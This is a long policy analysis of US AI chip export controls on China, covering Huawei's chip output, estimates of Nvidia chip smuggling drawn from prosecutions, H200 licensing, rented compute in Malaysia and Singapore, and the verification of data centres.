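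Better evidence of pre-training on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a delivery company that says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham estimates this took about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, three times as much as DeepSeek's V3 but a fiftieth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. He finds Meituan's claim technically plausible, though nobody can verify it independently. From what Meituan disclosed about memory, he thinks the chips were probably 910Bs or something similar. If they were 910Bs, many may have contained TSMC dies and Korean memory.

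### Did the controls create Huawei's market?

Huang blames American export controls for Huawei's rise and says they forced an American company to give up a $50 billion market. The timing fits his claim, since Huawei's sales grew as Nvidia's fell, and some Chinese companies switched their orders to Ascend when Washington tightened the rules again in November 2026. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese internet company Tencent, said the new ban on remote access would hurt China's AI industry in the short term but speed up development of domestic alternatives, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*.

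China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips long before the US export controls of 2022. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and Huawei first released CANN, the software for its AI chips, in 2018. Beijing also limits Nvidia's sales by requiring companies to get approval before importing chips that Washington allows. In November, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for that approval, according to Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). Nvidia would probably have lost business in China even under looser American rules.

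Epoch notes that China's leading developers still choose Nvidia when they can, so the country's older policy doesn't explain why they began adapting their software to Ascend when they did. The shortage gave them a reason to fix problems in Huawei's software. DeepSeek, which Shan and Patel expect to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028, has now published much of its work. This software may be the most lasting result of the controls, because other Chinese developers can keep using it even if Nvidia returns.

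Controls on components have limited Huawei's output. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough high-bandwidth memory for every die SMIC could make, Huawei could have produced more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, compared with about 300,000 using only Chinese memory. They favour stricter controls, and their higher figure is an upper limit because they assume SMIC would have given all its advanced capacity to Ascend chips. Still, restrictions on Nvidia's chips bring Huawei customers, while restrictions on memory and chipmaking tools keep it from supplying them. A government concerned only with holding back Huawei would relax the restrictions on Nvidia's chips and keep those on memory and tools, but Chinese developers would then get more compute.

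## Chip smuggling: estimates from court cases and the grey market

Smuggled Nvidia chips are another source for Chinese developers who need more or better chips than Huawei can supply. CSET's 2020 plan assumed that governments that controlled chip production could also decide who used the chips. Smuggling tests that assumption, but only the smugglers know how much they sell, so outsiders estimate the volume from court documents, press investigations and a good deal of guesswork.

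Few people had much reason to smuggle chips before 2024. Until late 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy chips barely weaker than Nvidia's best, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology. The US then banned those chips too, which left the much slower H20, and from April 2025 it required a licence even for that. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought over $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in the following three months. Restricted chips can sell there for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Chinese law doesn't forbid selling them, and Chinese universities and research institutes openly recorded purchases as late as November 2026, according to GZERO Media.

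### What prosecutors have proved and what they allege

Most known cases involve diversion, which means redirecting legally sold chips to a buyer who is barred from having them. Typically, a company in a country where Nvidia may sell its chips orders them, claims to be the final user and sends them on to China.

Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation in Texas, has produced some of the clearest admissions. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of these reached China, according to the local news site Covering Katy's *Fort Bend Man Pleads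 Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*. Epoch counts 1,776 chips in this case, which for $50 million would be a plausible $28,000 each. Prosecutors also charged two other men, who had not been convicted when the department announced the case.

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, Yih-Shyan Liaw, along with a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes orders worth about $2.5 billion by a company in Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025. The department alleges that at least $510 million of these servers went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. It is less exact about the rest, but Epoch quotes prosecutors as alleging that "most" of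 the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went there.

In October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The sales manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun's plea proves his own part in a conspiracy, but not Liaw's part or how much of the $2.5 billion reached China. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which said the alleged conduct broke its rules (AP, 2026, *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence*).

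The evidence about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker still. Bloomberg's review of trade records found that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion or more, since 2023. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so aren't necessarily in China, since they could be in a warehouse or in a data centre that the count missed. The Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed but has not charged it, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

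More cases followed in autumn 2026. Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles, was arrested on October 1 after an FBI investigation and charged with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers. Officials allege that he sold to the Chinese government, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Prosecutors in Taiwan had recently charged several people over 74 servers containing roughly $40 million of computing power. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* mentions nine people indicted there over Nvidia's B300 chips, possibly in the same case. None of these charges had yet been proven.

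### Counting chips as they leave

Epoch estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. It first added up the public allegations about 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed, and got about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.

Nearly nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases. Epoch's list counts all $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers as 141,000 H100e and all of Megaspeed's missing chips as 111,000. Counting only the $510 million of servers that prosecutors expressly say reached China, and leaving out Megaspeed, would reduce the total to about 59,000.

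Epoch therefore discounts the allegations. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It also assumes that reports are about 80 percent accurate overall. Taking the middle of each range leaves roughly 153,000 H100e.

The next step is to allow for smuggling that nobody has detected. If investigators and journalists have found a fraction *d* of the total, then:

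Total smuggled = detected amount ÷ *d*

Epoch's best guess for *d* is about 25 percent. Its main text gives a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. The table shows how much the choice matters.

| Detection rate | Total if all 282,000 H100e reached China | Total if 153,000 did |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
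| 60% | 470,000 | 260,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |
| 100% | 282,000 | 153,000 |

Epoch runs a Monte Carlo simulation rather than using single values like these. The simulation draws each uncertain number at random from its range, calculates the total and repeats this many times. The median result for diversion is 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, fairly close to the last column. The conflict between text and footnote mainly affects the low end, and it matters far less than whether the true rate is 10 or 25 percent.

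Epoch's guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Epoch expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than smuggling of some other goods, because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but large schemes are probably easier to detect than small ones. Dividing a $2.5 billion case by 25 percent implies another $7.5 billion of undetected smuggling. If most of the large schemes have already been detected, the estimate is too high.

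The arrest in the Lui case, however, came in October 2026, five months after Epoch published its estimate, although the alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. At $25,000 per H100e, the price implied by two other cases on Epoch's list, $300 million would buy about 12,000 H100e. One case of that size adds only 4 percent to the public total, but it shows that allegations about those years are still emerging.

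### Counting chips as they are resold

Epoch based its other estimate on the grey market inside China, where dealers openly sell chips that US rules bar them from importing. It multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year.

In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. Epoch uses a range of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024, and a wider one of 20 to 200 for 2025 because reporters published fewer counts that year. Sales per dealer are much harder to estimate. Many sellers had a few dozen chips a month, while one said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time and another described a single order for 2,000. Epoch's range is 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer a year, with a higher ceiling for the months when Washington restricted the H20,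 during which one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips.

As a rough calculation, about 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year. Epoch thinks about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers that reporters could find, so the total would be about 146,000 a year. The simulation allows for a few very large dealers, which raises the result. Its median for 2024 and 2025 together is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

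Epoch averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because court documents contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It is closer to the higher estimate despite the weighting because both distributions have a long tail of high values, and a very high draw raises an average more than a low draw reduces it.

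The combined interval is also narrower than either of the others, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. They may not be, because some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale in China could be the same ones that appear in the Super Micro indictment, and Epoch couldn't tell how many. Epoch also says the true total almost certainly exceeds 300,000, which is slightly too confident because its own interval starts below that figure.

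### Earlier estimates by CNAS and ChinaTalk

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Their 90 percent interval ran from about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk added its own simulation for 2025. Epoch's comparison gives these medians:

| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch |
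|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The first column doesn't add up to 452,000 because ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as a full H100, while Epoch treats about a third of them as slower A100s in the line for 2024. Epoch's own figures are higher mainly because it assumes smugglers dealt in newer models, with Blackwell chips making up about half of the 2025 total.

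The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch based much of its dealer calculation on the CNAS model. If CNAS misjudged the grey market, the later estimates share part of the error. A single case can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Super Micro charges became public.

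American officials have a lower estimate, but it is a minimum. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* cites a Bloomberg report that builders in western China planned dozens of data centres with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors, and that officials now think smugglers have delivered at least that many.

### A third of China's compute, 3 percent of the world's

Epoch estimates that 660,000 H100e was about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, roughly as much as xAI had. Nvidia is forecast to sell 23 million H100e in 2026, and at that rate it would sell 660,000 in about ten days. If the controls are meant to keep China's total compute far below America's, smuggling on this scale has done little to undermine them.

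The smuggled chips make up about a third of China's own compute. Epoch's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production, so smuggling increased its supply by more than half. Across Epoch's interval, the smuggled share ranges from about a fifth to more than half. ChinaTalk's lower estimate puts the share at a quarter of the compute inside China, or a sixth if the total includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also implies that China imported about as much compute illegally as legally.

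The share of world supply shows whether the United States has kept its lead, which also depends on how fast American companies buy chips. The premise of exclusion depends instead on the share of Chinese supply, which shows whether controls keep chips from the buyers they are supposed to exclude. A third, or even a quarter, is too much for that premise to hold as originally stated. It hasn't failed completely, because buyers who had to pay up to double the price for chips without a warranty almost certainly got fewer than they would have in an open market.

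A small share of the world's chips can also be enough for one important project. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took about 246 million H100-hours. A developer with 50,000 H100e, about 8 percent of the smuggled total, could do that much computation in seven months if it could connect the chips well. Most buyers seem to have obtained far fewer at a time, and mixed servers from many dealers would make a poor training cluster. But the number of smuggled chips doesn't by itself rule out a training run of that size.

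The best-known suspicion of this kind concerns DeepSeek, and the public evidence for it is thin. Maruccia writes in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that smuggled GPUs "reportedly" contributed to DeepSeek's model, but gives no source. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s, which it could have bought legally. The unnamed official who told Reuters that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's most advanced chips for V4 may have been right, but DeepSeek could have rented those chips abroad. The Justice Department's announcements of Gatekeeper and the Super Micro case mention customers in China but don't name DeepSeek.

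### Nvidia and its critics

Jensen Huang repeatedly said he had seen no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to Savov in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*. He also argued that the company's large servers were too big to smuggle. After the Super Micro charges, Nvidia called diversion "a losing proposition across the board" because it doesn't service or support diverted systems, and it called enforcement "rigorous and effective". No one has accused Nvidia of helping smugglers.

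The guilty pleas have disproved the strongest version of this defence, and the Taiwanese case, if prosecutors prove it, would show that size is not a major obstacle either. Nvidia's point about support is stronger, because large clusters break down often and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well other engineers can repair them. If many smuggled chips stand idle, the estimates overstate how much compute China gained, since none of them excludes broken chips.

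Critics think Nvidia should have noticed obvious warning signs. Daniel Remler, who once led AI policy at the State Department, said he had never received a straight answer about why Southeast Asia needed so many chips if they weren't serving Chinese customers. Bloomberg identified the buyer in the Super Micro case as OBON, a company in Bangkok. Officials say the buyer's servers needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre space that it didn't have, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres. Nvidia replied that a start-up's plans to grow in a friendly country were an opportunity for America, not a "red flag". It added that Chinese buyers don't need to smuggle now that Huawei's chips have improved.

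Growth plans could explain why an order exceeds a buyer's present capacity, but not why nobody later checked whether the data centres existed. Nvidia had a financial interest in not asking. In late 2026 the company set up an export control committee and said it would hire three compliance and security officers and require location checks at some data centres abroad, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*.

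### Who enforces the rules

Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they will use them and to accept inspections. GZERO Media reports that these inspections are often done by local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who have an incentive to keep selling. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that conspirators set up non-working replica servers to deceive both company auditors and Commerce Department inspectors.

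The Megaspeed investigation shows how slowly enforcement can move. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) gives the official timeline. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected the company with Singaporean officers in June, the same month Nvidia stopped selling to it. The government didn't add Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 23, 2026. Companies on the list need a licence to receive American exports and usually can't get one. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that officials cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which is a much lower standard than criminal proof.

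The delay was partly due to policy. Before that day, Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Reuters had reported that the administration was holding back DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid provoking Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and senators from both parties complained publicly about the wait. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* quotes the Democrat Maria Cantwell, who wrote to Commerce that "these failures to carry out the law" were giving away America's advantage.

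Even the effect of the listing is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, said it would hardly matter because Commerce had left out a provision covering goods made abroad with American technology, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. If so, the listing should still stop Megaspeed from buying those chips, at least under its own name.

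The Commerce and Justice Departments say they have charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling worth billions of dollars, and that Commerce's penalties in export cases have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden years. But most of the prosecutions came after the chips had left. Operation Gatekeeper recovered over $50 million in chips and cash, a tenth of what prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of the Super Micro scheme.

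American officials also depend on governments with different priorities. Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations about its servers. But Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his country doesn't enforce America's export controls, though it doesn't want companies to use it to get around them. Malaysia, where Megaspeed has data centres, plans to tell operators not to host or serve any of the seven companies that Washington listed in November. Washington extended its licensing rules to both countries that month, so it can now refuse a suspicious order before the chips leave the factory instead of trying to find them afterwards.

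## Export licences and rented chips: legal routes to compute

Chinese companies can also get American computing power legally, by buying chips that Washington has approved for sale or by renting time on chips in another country. The United States has rewritten the rules on these routes every year since 2022, so the rules and the licences issued under them show whether governments kept using their control over chips once they had it.

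### Tighter rules, then a rule nobody enforced

The controls of October 2022 covered only chips that were both fast and quick to exchange data with each other, so Nvidia could still sell China the H800. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles export licences, replaced the link-speed test with one for performance density, roughly a chip's speed for its size. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop chips from reaching China through third parties, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the new rules also covered overseas companies with headquarters in China.

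In January 2025 the departing Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). On May 13 the Trump administration announced it would drop the rule. The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand* described a draft replacement that July, but the administration didn't formally repeal or replace the rule until November 2026. Reuters notes that in the meantime data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent them.

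Policy on individual chips changed even faster. When the government began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025, it told Nvidia the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The ban lasted about three months. That summer Washington agreed to license the H20 and a similar AMD chip, and the companies agreed to pay the government 15 percent of the revenue.

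Some officials didn't see this as a deliberate change of strategy. They told The Wire China in *Walling Off China* (2025) that the White House had lost most of the staff who used to run export policy, which left decisions to the president. Licensing at Commerce had nearly stopped, with tens of thousands of applications waiting, so Chinese companies went without some chips and tools even though nobody had decided to deny them.

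The US also relaxed some export controls in exchange for Chinese concessions on rare earths and magnets, although early writers on compute governance had wanted leverage over AI. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they owned at least half of. It suspended the rule for a year in November, after Trump met Xi Jinping and China suspended its own restrictions on rare earths and magnets, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). BIS has since extended the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026).

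### The H200 decision

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25 percent share of the sales (Pillsbury 2026). The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. It is far better than the H20 but a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), the rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H200 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. BIS now considers each application from a buyer in China on its merits, instead of presuming that it will refuse, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes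 a second.

The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American order, and it may send China no more than half as many chips of that model as it ships to American customers. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States on their way to China, and the government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff.

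BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations abroad, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one it owned in Malaysia.

### What Washington approved and what arrived

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence data. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have provided at least 880,000 H100e, as much as Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output.

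Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties, and together they account for 31 percent of the total. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had seriously reviewed the security risks. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

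Far fewer chips reached their buyers:

| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Approved by BIS | 879,868 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Total that Beijing might admit, as reported in July | Under 200,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China, quarter ending October 25 | About 90,000 |

The last figure is a rough conversion. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200. At a reported Chinese price of $27,000 each, that would buy about 90,000 H200s, but according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the sum may include other Hopper chips. By May, Chinese companies had received no H200s, and in July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

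The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. It is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since 600,000 H200s would cost about $16 billion. Perhaps Nvidia or its distributors still owned most of them, or the sources overstated the number. American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips should have needed export licences even to reach Hong Kong.

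Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should use Chinese processors first for inference. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each. By late October, the shortage had pushed the price of a server with eight H200s above 6 million yuan (about $900,000), three times the price a year before.

On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. She gave no reason. Few H200s had reached China legally by then, but American export controls explain little of this, because Washington had approved several times as many as Beijing would let in.

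A weaker chip may turn out to be the larger legal route. CNA cites a report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules and are worth over $35 billion in total at list price. Such cards could also explain why IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, when hardly any H200s had arrived.

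### Renting chips in Johor

Until November 2026, a data-centre company in Malaysia or Singapore could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence. A Chinese developer could then rent them, send over its data, train a model and bring the weights back to China. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* (2025) mentions a Chinese company whose engineers reportedly physically carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia.

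Renting the chips was lawful because export law regulates the movement of goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a computer receives none of these. BIS had said so in guidance that WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes. Renting also let the developer use Blackwell chips, which it could not legally buy.

Chinese companies seem to have got more compute by renting chips abroad than from smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's estimates put smuggled chips at a quarter of the compute inside China at the end of 2025, or a sixth if the total includes chips rented abroad. If both fractions are right, Chinese companies were renting about twice as much compute as smugglers had brought in, or roughly 900,000 H100e. The fractions are rounded, so this figure could easily be off by a few hundred thousand.

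Other evidence also suggests a large market. Chinese companies lease about 65 percent of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times, though some of it may hold ordinary servers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that restricting remote access could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That amount would buy more than a million B300s at roughly $40,000 each.

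The US government keeps more control over chips that are rented than over chips that are sold, because it can press a data centre to end a contract but can't recall a chip already sold to a buyer in Shanghai.

### What the November rule changes

The replacement rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or about 20 other countries. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing a cluster between buildings.

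A developer renting 750 H100s could repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months, if it used them as efficiently as DeepSeek used its own chips. Training Grok 4 on them would take 37 years. The limit therefore allows useful work but not a frontier training run. A company might rent 750 chips at each of several unconnected sites, but that would suit inference better than training.

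Chip sellers now have to ask who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the operator can't or won't answer, BIS presumes the seller knew about the forbidden use. The rule also covers chips already installed and the foreign data centres of American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an exemption for systems used only to recommend products or content, which could matter a great deal to a company such as ByteDance.

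BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the seller files monthly reports.

The rule may not survive in this form. Congress hasn't passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill BIS had earlier supported that would give it power over cloud services, and WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether existing law allows everything in the rule. BIS also claims that exporting chips for a data centre whose main remote user was Chinese always required a licence, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier guidance. It invites companies that thought otherwise to report themselves.

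In December 2026 it was too early to see any effect. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit had 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, and BIS will decide these applications case by case. If BIS approves them as readily as Kessler reportedly wanted to approve H200s, much of the renting could continue.

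### The dispute over selling H200s

Jensen Huang's main argument for selling to China is that American chips keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while bans push Chinese rivals to improve. Kessler defended the H200 decision in similar terms. Huawei's progress with its software gives the argument some support, but dependence also requires Beijing's consent, which it withheld for most of 2026. Chinese officials reserved H200s for training, where Huawei's chips are weakest, and kept the growing inference market for Huawei. Sales on those terms would help Chinese developers while taking few customers from Huawei.

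The revenue argument was also weaker in 2026 than it would have been if demand for chips had been weak. Kress said Nvidia's order backlog was so large that the November rule wouldn't reduce its total sales at all, which would mean that other customers will buy any chips China doesn't.

Opponents worry mostly about the extra compute. At a House hearing in January, lawmakers and witnesses played down fears that China was about to overtake the United States in AI but warned that better chips would strengthen China's AI and military, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to restrict such exports, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

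The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that BIS's volume limit would allow exports of up to a million H200s. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) put their combined compute at about four times what China could produce itself that year. Epoch's later estimate of Huawei's production is much higher, and by that estimate a million H200s would provide only slightly more compute than domestic production.

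IFP also argued that new chip production for China leaves fewer chips for American buyers if three conditions hold: Chinese and American orders need the same inputs, at least one of those inputs is scarce, and that scarce input would otherwise go into chips for American customers. IFP found that all three very probably held in 2026. The H200 competes with newer chips for memory, packaging and factory time, and suppliers had sold out of all of them. When Chinese orders stalled in March, Nvidia reportedly moved H200 production capacity to its Rubin chips for American customers.

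American customers would lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained from H200 sales. The H200 uses six stacks of memory and Nvidia's B200 uses eight of the same kind, so 100,000 H200s take the memory for 75,000 B200s. Each B200 has about 2.3 times the rated speed of an H200, and 0.75 × 2.3 is about 1.7. This estimate assumes that memory makers can't increase supply, which was nearly true in 2026 but may not stay true.

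The case is much weaker for chips that Nvidia had already made. In late 2025 it had about 700,000 H200s in stock, and recorded quarterly sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from a peak of 791,000 to 23,000. American companies evidently preferred to wait for newer chips, though some might have bought H200s at the Chinese price. Neither Chinese nor American developers were using the chips in Hong Kong, which is hard for either side to defend.

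### How far the allies followed

CSET's plan depended on the Netherlands and Japan restricting chipmaking equipment alongside the United States. Both did so in 2023, and according to Mondaq, BIS's equipment rule that October was an attempt to match them. In December 2024 BIS extended its authority over foreign-made equipment but exempted these two countries, which have their own licensing systems. The agreement among the three countries has always been narrower than Washington wanted, as ASML's large DUV sales to China show.

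South Korea and Taiwan follow American policy largely because American law reaches their factories. BIS claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, even after another company has built them into a server. Neither TSMC nor Samsung could easily do without that technology. Samsung kept selling high-bandwidth memory to China until the American ban took effect. Taiwan has taken some steps of its own, such as adding Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025.

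After TSMC made processors for Huawei through an intermediary, BIS also began requiring foundries in January 2025 to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, for instance because BIS recognises the designer. The November rule removed some of the ways around that presumption. Designers from Taiwan and most allied countries can qualify for recognition fairly easily, but Israeli designers need specific approval, so the rule also affects some companies from friendly countries.

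### Harsher than in 2021?

Heim suggested in 2021 that exports of AI hardware would probably face harsher restrictions, and they soon did. At the time, Nvidia could sell China its best chip, the A100, without a licence. Even blacklisted companies received a great deal of American technology. In the six months from November 2020, Commerce approved licences worth almost $103 billion for suppliers of Huawei and SMIC, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. BIS warned then that approvals alone were a poor guide to what was exported, and the H200 figures have since confirmed this.

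By December 2026 Chinese companies could not legally buy Blackwell chips or anything newer, needed a licence to buy the H200, and were about to need one to rent more than a small cluster abroad. Restrictions were strictest on paper in January 2025, but for most of the following 22 months the US government either declined to enforce rules or made exceptions to them. Chinese developers could rent Blackwells in Johor throughout that time.

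## Whether AI computing can be detected and verified

Rules about who may use a chip and where require someone to check both. Hwang and Anderljung expected such checks to work because chips take up space, draw power and are made in only a few factories. But an analyst can find a large data centre without learning how many chips are inside, or count the chips without learning what they compute. A government that knows all this about its own companies may still have no way to prove it to a rival government.

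### Finding the buildings

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. Its researchers usually get their first hint of a site from a company announcement, news story or social-media post, then search for it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large area of newly cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

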